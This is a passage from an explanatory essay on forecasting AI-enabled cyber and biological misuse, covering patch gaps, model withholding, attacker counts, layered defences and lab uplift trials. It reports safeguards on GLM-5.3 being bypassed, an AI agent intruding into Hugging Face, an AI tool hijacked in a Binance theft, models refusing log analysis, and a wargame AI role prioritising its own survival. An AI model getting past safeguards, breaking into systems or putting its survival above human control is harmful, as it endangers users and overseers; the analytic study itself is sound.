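The delay is shorter for companies that repair their own code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in one release while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a weaker model. A bank should therefore expect to repair its own app much sooner than the open-source components inside it, so a forecast needs a separate date for each.

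### What an unpatched flaw is worth to an attacker

The flaw-discovery formula assumed that defenders fix everything they find. Dropping that assumption means replacing the number of flaws found with the number patched:

expected usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws still unpatched

Suppose a set of programs has 1,000 flaws and the criminal group finds 100 of them.

| Defender | Flaws patched | Flaws the group can use |
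|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Finds and patches 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Finds and patches 900 | 900 | 10 |
| Finds 900 and patches 14% | 126 | 87 |

A defender who finds 900 flaws and patches 14% of them is barely better off than one who finds and patches 100. A forecaster who counted the flaws found instead of the flaws patched would expect the group to have 10 usable flaws, when it has 87.

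The group may be able to use more than 87 of its 100 flaws against a particular bank, because Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. If the bank has installed only half of the 126 patches, the group can use about 94.

If the group and the defenders use similar models and find many of the same flaws, the backlog of known but unpatched flaws becomes more dangerous, because the group will find many of them too. There is some evidence of such overlap. By November, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger, more than a fifth, were labeled "duplicate". VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, though some duplicates could be Anthropic's models reporting one flaw twice.

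Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the 90-day disclosure period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. The new deadline for serious flaws applies in 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that the deadline is shorter because AI makes it more likely that someone else will rediscover a flaw. If, for illustration, the chance of rediscovery is 5% a month, there is a 14% chance that someone else will find a secret, unpatched flaw within 90 days, compared with 5% within 30 days. But a maintainer who can't meet the shorter deadline may see the details published before there is a fix.

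### When defence helps the attacker

Publishing a fix can help attackers because it shows where the flaw was. The period between a fix becoming public and users receiving it is called the *patch gap*. It used to matter less, since turning a fix into a working attack took time and expertise.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could exploit the gap in web browsers. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on them. The $1,000 per version excludes the cost of preparing the experiment, which brought Epoch's spending on Firefox to more than $100,000. A criminal group starting from nothing would also have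 to pay for preparation, though probably only once.

When Anthropic ran a similar test with its own models in June, it noted that Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because the browser downloads its updates automatically. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week. In a bank that tests every patch before a monthly installation, the gap could be several times as long. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes a researcher whose team saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and aim it at government customers. If the bank takes 30 days to install a patch and the attacker needs two days to build an exploit, the bank is open to attack for 28 days. If the bank installs the patch in seven days, it is open to attack for five.

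The result from Ament and colleagues means a forecaster can't count a flaw as closed on the day the fix appears. For users who install the fix late, the risk may be highest just after that day. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attack or defence overall.

Defenders' own AI tools can also add weaknesses. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of the company's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element and that the rest of the theft needed no AI.

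A forecast in which everyone has the technology has to include what each defender connects it to. If a bank patches 126 of 1,000 flaws but installs AI tools that bring 200 new ones, it ends up with 1,074. The Binance theft is one case, so it can't show how often this happens. But an AI tool with access to payment systems is an obvious target, and a bank may well give it that access before learning how to protect it.

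### Organisations that fall behind

Average delays are a poor guide to what a criminal group can steal, because the group can choose its victims. Suppose that, of 100 banks, 60 install a patch within a week, 30 take a month and ten take a year. The typical bank is safe after a week, but the group can keep attacking the last ten for eleven months after the other 90 have installed the patch.

Some organisations are slow to fix flaws because they lack staff or run old systems that staff are afraid to change. Others have to wait because the fix goes to someone else first. Saini's *Security and Vendor response* describes companies that pool AI-discovered flaws in private, develop the fixes in secret and deliver them to paying subscribers or vetted members before the public. The companies justify this by citing the patch gap, arguing that prompt publication helps attackers if they can turn a public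 fix into an exploit within hours. But those who can't pay or don't qualify then have to wait longer. Mozilla follows a milder version of this practice. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, it normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who update slowly.

The experts Axios interviewed in July expected defenders to see gains from AI two to three years after attackers start to automate. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement. The companies in Glasswing were clearly gaining much sooner, but the estimate is more believable for a small bank or a town hospital.

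Organisations that are slow to patch can still protect themselves in other ways. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and full logs that let staff notice an intruder. At one bank in Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, which no software patch would have prevented. A forecaster who assumes a bank is defenceless until it has patched everything will overestimate thefts.

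Jamie Bernardi and colleagues apply this thinking to society as a whole in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). As more developers become able to build a dangerous capability, it becomes harder to control who has it, so they argue that society must also reduce the harm done once the capability has spread. They divide the possible measures into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For bank theft, this could mean prosecuting people who sell hacking services, strengthening the banks' systems, and making it quick to freeze and reverse a stolen transfer, which can work even if every patch comes too late.

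Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET, calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide spread an *adaptation buffer*. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use this time to prepare, because as AI gets cheaper, stopping the spread altogether would require ever more intrusive controls.

Glasswing shows how short a buffer can be. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. They also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experiments did not trigger the safeguards either. Four or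 five months is enough time to patch a browser, but not to replace a bank's old payment system or train thousands of security staff. Toner's argument is strongest for preparations that can be finished within the buffer or that began before it.

### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

Withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get something as good. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this effect for three groups: sophisticated attackers, who can steal a model or find a substitute; opportunistic attackers, who mostly use what is freely available; and the many ordinary defenders.

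In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. Attackers therefore wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17, so restriction delays defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. A year after the decision to withhold, 39% of the sophisticated attackers (e^(−0.95)) and 50% of the defenders (e^(−0.70)) would still lack a substitute. An immediate open release would have helped these attackers and defenders.

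The share is nearly 100% for opportunistic attackers, whose rate is close to zero. They gain the most from open release, and the gang of ten has more in common with them than with a state's hackers. Forecasters could therefore be right to conclude that withholding a model does some good against the gang but none against North Korea.

Commey also analyses a compromise in which selected defenders get the model first and everyone else gets it later. The head start is useful only if those defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the yearly rate at which the defenders finish, λ the rate at which attackers get a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that the defenders finish around time t is proportional to μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying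 the two and adding up over the whole window gives

∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) · e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defenders beat the attackers given unlimited time. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

With λ = 0.95, the results are:

| Average time defenders need | μ | Six-month window | One-year window | No time limit |
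|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| 1 year | 1 | 32% | 44% | 51% |
| 6 months | 2 | 52% | 64% | 68% |

If defenders need two years on average, doubling the window from six months to a year raises their chance of finishing in time from 18% to 26%. Doubling their speed instead raises it to 32%. Paying maintainers to write and test patches may therefore protect more people than withholding the model for longer.

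Z.ai gave its security partners early access to GLM-5.3 but released the model's weights after only two weeks of testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. With λ = 0.95, defenders who need six months on average would have about a 7% chance of finishing in time, and those who need two weeks on average would have about a 62% chance.

The formula assumes that attackers catch up at a constant rate, although open releases have come at fairly regular intervals. If attackers get an equal model after exactly five months, defenders finish first 57% of the time with μ = 2 and 19% of the time with μ = 0.5. These results are close to the six-month figures, so the assumption makes little difference here.

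A bigger limitation is that the formula describes one typical defender with one job to finish. A partner that has patched 80% of its serious flaws counts as having failed, even though it is much safer than before. Even when a partner has patched everything, thousands of its customers can still be exposed because they haven't installed the updates. Commey also stresses that his values for λ and μ are illustrative. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers take to get a substitute, or how long ordinary defenders take to turn access into working protection.

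### Early access or broad release

One argument for giving selected defenders early access is that a few companies and projects write code that billions of people use, so one fix can protect all of them. Glasswing gave the model to many of these companies while most criminals had nothing comparable.

Those who favour broad release answer that 200 organisations can't protect everyone else. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran into this problem in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the first commercial models it tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2,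 an open-weight model running on its own machines. Commey warns against drawing strong conclusions from this case, since nobody compared the models under equal conditions and an open release would not necessarily have prevented the break-in.

His model doesn't settle the dispute either. He ran it with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on which assumptions he varied and how far, so they aren't probabilities. Permanent control was best in 32% of cases when he used a wider range of assumptions, and in 8% when he used a narrower one.

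Whether early access or broad release is better probably depends on who has to do the protecting. Early access suits flaws in common software, which a few maintainers can repair for everyone. Broad release helps less there, because maintainers in 2026 had enough people finding flaws but too little time to deal with them. Aspen Digital also names checking, maintainers' capacity and the uptake of patches as the limits. Broad release matters more for work that each organisation has to do on its own network, such as finding an intruder or correcting unsafe settings.

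Commey suggests tying the length of defenders' early access to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a fixed date. This would also help forecasters, because the developer would have to publish the defenders' progress. But defenders would still lose their head start if another company released an equally capable open-weight model before they had finished.

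## Counting attackers when one success is enough

The calculations so far have followed one criminal group. But a model that anyone can download is also available to every other group, and to people who want to do something much worse than rob a bank. If attackers and defenders grow stronger together, each attacker's chance of success may stay the same while the number of attackers rises. Total losses from theft then rise roughly in proportion. Other harms, such as a deliberate epidemic, are so large that the forecaster mainly needs to know the chance that anyone succeeds at all:

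chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n attackers has a chance p of succeeding in a given year, the chance that all of them fail that year is (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each capable attacker's chance of success in a given year, p, is 1 in 100,000. The yearly risk of at least one success is then 1% with 1,000 attackers and 63% with 100,000, even though each attacker is no more likely to succeed. If better defences halve p, the risk from 100,000 attackers is still 39%. To bring it back to 1%, the defenders would have to cut p by a factor of 100, the same factor by which the number of attackers rose.

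The number n should count only the people who would try, who are far fewer than those who have the technology. If ten million people can run a model and one in 10,000 of them would use it for mass harm, n is 1,000. Nobody knows that fraction well, and when the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is small, a tenfold error in n changes that chance about tenfold.

The formula also assumes that all attackers are equally skilled. When the chances of success are small, the overall risk depends mainly on their sum, and a few people can account for most of it. If 100,000 attackers have no chance and ten others each have a chance of 1 in 100, the risk is almost 10%. A forecaster who tested a hundred typical attackers would probably miss all ten and conclude that the risk was negligible.

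The other assumption is that attackers succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that they can succeed only when a particular weakness is open. This happens in one year out of ten, and p is then 1 in 10,000, so the average p is still 1 in 100,000. With 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one success in any given year is about 10% instead of 63%, but about ten attackers would succeed in a year when the weakness is open. Shared weaknesses can therefore make disasters rarer but larger.

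### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom considered the extreme version of this problem in 2018. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No ball can be put back, because a technology can't be uninvented. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

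His best-known example is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need rare materials and a large industry, but suppose anyone could make one by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Sooner or later someone would use one on a city, and governments would have to decide whether to ban glass, metal or electricity. In the formula, p is now so large that even a few attackers pose an unacceptable risk. If each has an even chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 99.9%.

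One objection is that very few people want to cause mass harm. Most violent groups have political aims and need supporters, whom a massacre would drive away. Another objection is that most people who try fail, because they quarrel, make mistakes or get caught. Both are good reasons to choose low values of n and p for present technology, but they are weaker against the thought experiment, which assumes a weapon that incompetent people can use. Even if only one adult in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, that would be several thousand people worldwide.

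Hanson (2018) raises a better objection in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. He doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to anything like easy nuclear weapons, and he also warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom himself left open whether the hypothesis is true.

His possible remedies include stronger global governance and far more preventive policing, which might mean watching everyone all the time. Whoever controlled such a system could use it to stay in power permanently, and living under it might push more people into the apocalyptic residual. The policing might also be inadequate, because even if it stopped 99% of those ten attackers' attempts, the risk would still be about 5% a year, or 39% over a decade.

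The case for surveillance depends heavily on the number of attackers. Suppose surveillance prevents half of all attacks but brings a 1% yearly chance of lasting dictatorship. If there are 1,000 attackers with the original p of 1 in 100,000, surveillance lowers the risk of an attack by only half a percentage point, so it's worthwhile only if the attack would be more than twice as bad as the dictatorship. With 100,000 attackers, it lowers the risk by 24 percentage points.

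### Many layers against many attackers

For hacking, there is a more hopeful answer that doesn't require watching everyone. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks what happens if AI produces huge numbers of attacks that each try something different. Today's mass attacks mostly repeat one method, so a given target usually stops all of them or none. Lohn assumes that an attacker has to get through several layers of defence, such as passwords, restricted permissions and intrusion detection. The chance that at least one attempt passes every layer is

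1 − (1 − p^n)^N

where p is now the chance that one layer fails, n is the number of layers and N is the number of attempts.

Lohn uses layers that each fail 43% of the time, which is a poor record. Ten of them still hold the risk from five attempts to about 0.1%. The formula gives these results for larger numbers:

| Layers | 5 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 19% | Almost 100% |
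| 15 | 0.002% | 0.3% | 96% |
| 20 | Under 0.001% | 0.005% | 5% |
| 25 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 0.07% |

At least one of a million attempts will almost certainly get through ten layers, but 25 layers keep the risk below the original 0.1%. Defenders need fewer than three extra layers to offset each tenfold increase in attempts, because each layer multiplies the risk by 0.43, while each attempt only adds to it. They could also keep ten layers and improve each one so that it fails about 13% of the time instead of 43%.

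Lohn gets a similar result for layers that only slow an intruder down until someone notices. If getting through a layer takes as long as defenders need, on average, to detect an intruder, the chance of passing it unseen is 37%. With 20 such layers, the chance that at least one of a million attempts succeeds is about 0.2%. If AI speeds up both sides equally, each attempt is as likely to fail as before. Attackers can make more attempts in the same time, but a few more layers can offset this. If defenders become half as fast relative to intruders, the chance of passing each layer rises to 61%, and a breach is almost certain with the same 20 layers and million attempts. So in this model, a modest lead in speed matters more than a very large number of attackers.

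### Shared weaknesses, learning and missing layers

These results depend on the layers failing independently, which they won't if they run on the same AI model or accept the same administrator password. Suppose that one attempt in a million exploits a shared weakness to get past all 25 layers. The chance that at least one of a million attempts succeeds then rises from 0.07% to 63%, and adding more layers with the same weakness won't reduce it.

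Attackers who learn are a bigger problem. An attacker who has to pass 25 of these weak layers by luck, all in one attempt, would need about 1.5 billion attempts on average. If each layer stays broken once the attacker has beaten it, Lohn's formula gives an average of only 33 failed attempts:

failed attempts = n × (1 − p) / p

The defence then depends on catching the attacker during those failures and repairing what they broke. If each failure has a 5% chance of being detected, a single attacker has about an 18% chance of getting through undetected. With ten attackers, there is an 87% chance that at least one does.

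Harder layers help here because they force the attacker to fail more often. In Lohn's example, each of 15 layers takes an average of 20 attempts to break, again with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. The risk that any of 100,000 learning attackers gets through is below 5%. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate would cut that risk to about one in 100 million. Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, since defenders might be listening. That assumption is doubtful for a gang running a thousand copies of one model, because the copies could pool everything they find in private.

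Finally, some targets have few layers. Lohn notes that this may be true of services exposed to the internet, and that extra layers cost money and get in people's way. Suppose one bank has 25 weak layers and another has five. An attempt against the second bank succeeds 1.5% of the time, and attackers can choose to go there. Using the average of 15 layers would put the chance of success at about three in a million. A forecaster should therefore count the layers at the weakest target that would satisfy the attacker. For thieves that may be a small bank, and for someone who wants to start an epidemic it may be whichever country or supplier checks least.

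### Biological attacks

The number of attackers matters more in biology than in hacking, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond the people first infected and remedies take longer to distribute. Software makers can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, while the first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public, which was exceptionally fast.

The best-known case of failure is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with thousands of members, ample money and several trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to spread disease and toxins in and around Tokyo, but these attacks are not known to have killed anyone. At least one failed because the cult used a harmless strain of bacteria. The cult then turned to chemical weapons, and in 1995 killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

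Aum's failures show that money and degrees aren't enough, but they are too few to justify an estimate as low as 1 in 100,000. If a group fails ten times and the forecaster counts half a success, the estimated chance of success is 5% per attempt. Showing with reasonable confidence that the true chance is below 1 in 100,000 would take roughly 300,000 independent failures, and Aum's weren't independent, since the same people could repeat the same mistakes. Aum's failures also don't show whether a good adviser would have caught those mistakes, which is why researchers have started to test AI on beginners.

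### Trials of AI in the laboratory

The largest such test with real laboratory work is a randomised trial by the research group Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their safety filters. The staff judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

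Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further in almost every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They had planned for far more people to finish, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is good evidence that those models do not have a very large effect on beginners, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

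Even a moderate effect matters when there are many attackers. If p rises by a factor of 1.4, the 63% risk from 100,000 attackers becomes about 75%, and the 1% risk from a thousand becomes 1.4%.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations in November 2026 and found that bad advice was partly to blame for the result. Many people had taken the result as proof that the obstacle is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. In one task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but by their last attempt only 29 were using both the right materials and the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.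 The paper also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect.

Results from other studies vary with the task. In the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, the results somewhat favoured the AI group, but there were only ten participants. The effect is much larger for work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a 2026 study of eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, in which beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. A forecaster who applied that factor to laboratory work would probably overestimate the danger from beginners, at least with the models of 2025.

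The choice of participants may matter more than the choice of task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Such people could be the ten skilled attackers among the 100,000. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that inexperience is a weak protection anyway, since the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Like Rodriguez, they work at SecureBio, which exists to reduce biological risks, but their argument is consistent with the 41% figure.

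### What the trials hold fixed

Such a trial measures what the attacker gains from AI and holds the defenders fixed. Participants in the Active Site trial didn't have to buy materials from a supplier who might refuse, set up a laboratory or hide from the police, and nobody used AI to spot a suspicious order or develop a treatment sooner. If AI makes attackers 1.4 times as likely to succeed but also helps suppliers and police stop half of the attempts that would have worked, the 63% risk falls to about 50%.

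The trials hold n fixed too, because the researchers recruit and pay the participants. In the Active Site trial, participants with AI were more likely to start the tasks. If the same is true outside the trial, AI may increase the number of people who try, and comparing success rates among recruits can't measure that increase.

Some developers compare a new model with an existing one instead of with the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which beginners used either Beam or Kimi K3 for five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. This comparison measures only Beam's marginal risk over Kimi K3. The trial was too small to produce a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work.

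A large gain for beginners doesn't necessarily raise the total risk by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold gain in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### The balance between attack and defence in biology

Bengio and colleagues, writing before the Active Site results came out, describe substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises biological risk overall. On the attack side, they report that one model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virus experiments, and that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help beginners make weapons. They also cite a survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology, of which only 3% had any safeguards. On the defence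 side, they list screening of synthetic DNA orders, better monitoring for new diseases, cleaner indoor air and drugs that work against many viruses. They think using AI to detect diseases and develop vaccines and drugs will probably be an important part of the defence.

These measures can work as layers in Lohn's sense, but a bank can put more layers around its payment system. With five layers that each fail 43% of the time, about one attempt in 70 gets through, so a hundred attempts give a 77% chance of at least one success. If defenses in biology can't have 25 layers, each layer has to be much stronger, and reducing the number of people who try matters more than it does in hacking.

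Defences that slow the spread of any disease have an advantage that Lohn's model leaves out. Suppose each infected person would infect 1.5 others, and cleaner air and similar measures cut transmission by 40%. Each person then infects 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. That protection holds against the thousandth attacker as well as the first, as long as none of them uses a disease that spreads much more easily. But fitting enough buildings with better ventilation takes years, so a forecast for next year should count only what people have already installed.

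## Combining the estimates and testing them

To combine separate estimates into one forecast, a forecaster can describe a few situations the actor might face, estimate its chance of success in each, and weight each chance by how likely that situation is. Suppose that the criminal group will attempt one very large theft next year.

| Situation when the group strikes | Weight | Chance of success | Weight × chance |
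|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group has the model | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Banks have it too, but their defences are late | 50% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Banks have it and their defences are ready | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 36.5% |

A forecast that held other actors fixed would give 60%. A forecaster who assumed that banks are protected as soon as they have the model would move the middle 50% into the last row and get 21.5%.

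The weights come from two earlier estimates. The banks have a 70% chance of having the model by the time the group strikes and, if they have it, a 2 in 7 chance that their defences are ready. If the banks were certain to have the model but no quicker to use it, the group's chance would fall from 36.5% to about 26%. It would fall to 5% only if the banks' defences were also ready.

To see which weight matters most, the forecaster can raise each by ten points and shrink the other two in proportion.

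| Change | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Only the group has the model: 30% to 40% | 39.9% | +3.4 points |
| Defences are late: 50% to 60% | 36.2% | −0.3 points |
| Defences are ready: 20% to 30% | 32.6% | −3.9 points |

The weight on ready defences matters most. The weight on late defences hardly matters, because the 35% estimate for that situation is close to the average of the other two, which is 38%. But the accuracy of the 35% estimate matters a good deal. A ten-point error in it moves the result by five points, compared with three for the same error in the 60% estimate and two in the 5% estimate.

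The calculation assumes that the group's timing does not depend on the state of the defences. A group that can tell when banks are unprepared will strike then, so the first two rows should get more weight than their share of the time. There may also be situations beyond these three, such as a government taking the model away from the banks. If the forecaster reserves 10% probability for unforeseen situations and has no idea what the group's chance would be in them, the answer is between 33% and 43%.

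For forecasts of harm, analysts often multiply instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a standard national security formula, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and notes that AI may change all three at once. If AI triples the threat, halves the vulnerability and makes each success 20% more damaging, the risk rises by a factor of 1.8, whereas counting only the change in threat would give a factor of 3.

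All of these inputs are judgements. Four methods can improve them, and each is good at something different.

### Net assessment

Andrew Marshall directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015. His staff compared the United States with a rival over years or decades, one area at a time, such as a war in Central Europe or at sea. They looked at each side's strengths and weaknesses, how the sides differed, and where trends were heading. Marshall wanted a diagnosis of the competition and left recommendations to others.

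In the early 1970s the CIA estimated that military spending took up roughly 6 to 8% of the Soviet economy. Marshall thought this was much too low, and in 1976 the CIA raised its estimate to 11 to 13%. The estimate rose mostly because Soviet tanks cost more than the CIA had thought, not because there were more of them. A long competition would therefore strain the Soviets more than you would expect from counting their weapons.

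A net assessment of the criminal group might show that it moves fast and has no branches to protect, but knows few people who can launder large sums. The banks have plenty of money but take weeks to install a patch. If the group can launder only $3 million a month, a model that doubles the number of accounts it can break into may not increase its income. A forecast about a technology can easily miss this limit because all its steps concern the technology.

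The method's weakness is that it rests on the judgement of a few people and usually produces no probability. Most of Marshall's studies were secret, so outsiders can't work out how often they were right. A net assessment also inherits the errors in its data. One that relied on the bomber counts of 1955 would have overestimated the Soviet bomber force.

### Wargames

In a wargame, another person chooses the rival's moves and tries to win, so the forecaster no longer decides how the rival will react.

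Organisers can easily lose this advantage. In Millennium Challenge, a 2002 American military exercise, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle so that nobody could intercept them, and sank 16 American ships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers then refloated the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do next, so the rest of the exercise was close to a forecast that holds other actors fixed.

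Several groups now run wargames about AI. In Intelligence Rising, players represent the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu as they race to develop advanced AI. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games, almost 200 hours of play over four years. They found that racing was destabilising and that players often made international agreements, which proved fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and a sudden crisis could change the course of a game. These findings are the facilitators' impressions of games they ran themselves, so they are more useful for identifying possible outcomes than for estimating how likely each one is.

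The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and the project has since turned the scenario into a game. As the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance describes it in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, players take the roles of the US government, a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AI systems. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. A facilitator plays the rest of the world, decides whether contested actions work, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. Dice also determined the AI's values, and his roll made it put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. He admits that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be.

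In one of these games, an unusually cautious and competent American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the cautious and competent country, and the AI systems won easily. China had fewer chips and less influence than the United States, so it had little to offer in return for a pause. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence. The public had access to the best AI for part of this second game, but that barely affected the result. The five largest groups of AI systems held roughly 90% of the computing power and money.

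That last detail is a useful warning about shared access in very unequal amounts, but two games are little evidence. The players also couldn't test the most important assumptions, because the scenario fixes how fast AI improves and the facilitator's rulings determine much of the balance between attack and defence.

Repeating a game a few times still leaves much uncertainty about how often an outcome would occur. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of an exercise in which players act as the senior officials who advise the US president during an AI crisis. If all four runs of such an exercise ended the same way, the true frequency of that ending could still be as low as about 47%, since 0.47⁴ is roughly 5%. All the players in this exercise are on the American side, so it is better evidence of how the US government might respond than of what its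 opponent would do next.

### Simulations

A simulation can vary all the inputs at once, thousands of times, and count how often each result appears. It takes few resources and can reveal combinations that a forecaster changing one number at a time would miss, but the forecaster may mistake the count for a probability.

Suppose a bank will take between one and five months to repair a flaw, and criminals will get a model that can find it in two to six months. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two are unrelated, the criminals get the model before the repair is finished in 28% of simulated runs. If a more cautious analyst widens the repair range to one to nine months, that share rises to 63%. It rises without any new evidence about banks or criminals, because the second analyst has allowed for a longer repair and treated nine months as just as likely as three.

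The result also depends on whether the inputs are correlated. With the original ranges, if faster AI progress speeds up the repair and the criminals equally, so that the repair always takes a month less than the criminals do, the criminals never arrive first. If the banks are slowest exactly when the criminals are fastest, the criminals arrive first in 38% of runs. Many simulations draw each input independently because that is easiest to program, but independence is a strong assumption, and the text describing the simulation may not mention it.

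Some conclusions don't depend on the ranges because they follow from the structure of the model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model attackers and defenders who both use AI and keep improving. They find that monitoring loses its value unless defenders keep renewing it, while removing a dangerous ability from a system protects it against attackers of any strength. They also prove that no amount of monitoring can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. But the proof depends mostly on the assumption that review can't catch an irreversible action before it happens, which isn't true of a bank that can hold a large transfer for a day. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and say the model still has to be fitted to real data.

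A reader should find out who chose the input ranges and why, then look for the value at which the conclusion changes. "The group probably succeeds if repairs take longer than four months" is a more useful finding than "the group succeeds in 28% of runs", because the reader can find out how long repairs take.

### Expert surveys

In a survey, the same people can give estimates with and without a defence, which is close to the comparison this kind of forecast needs. The best example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people who had done very well in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

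| Condition | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
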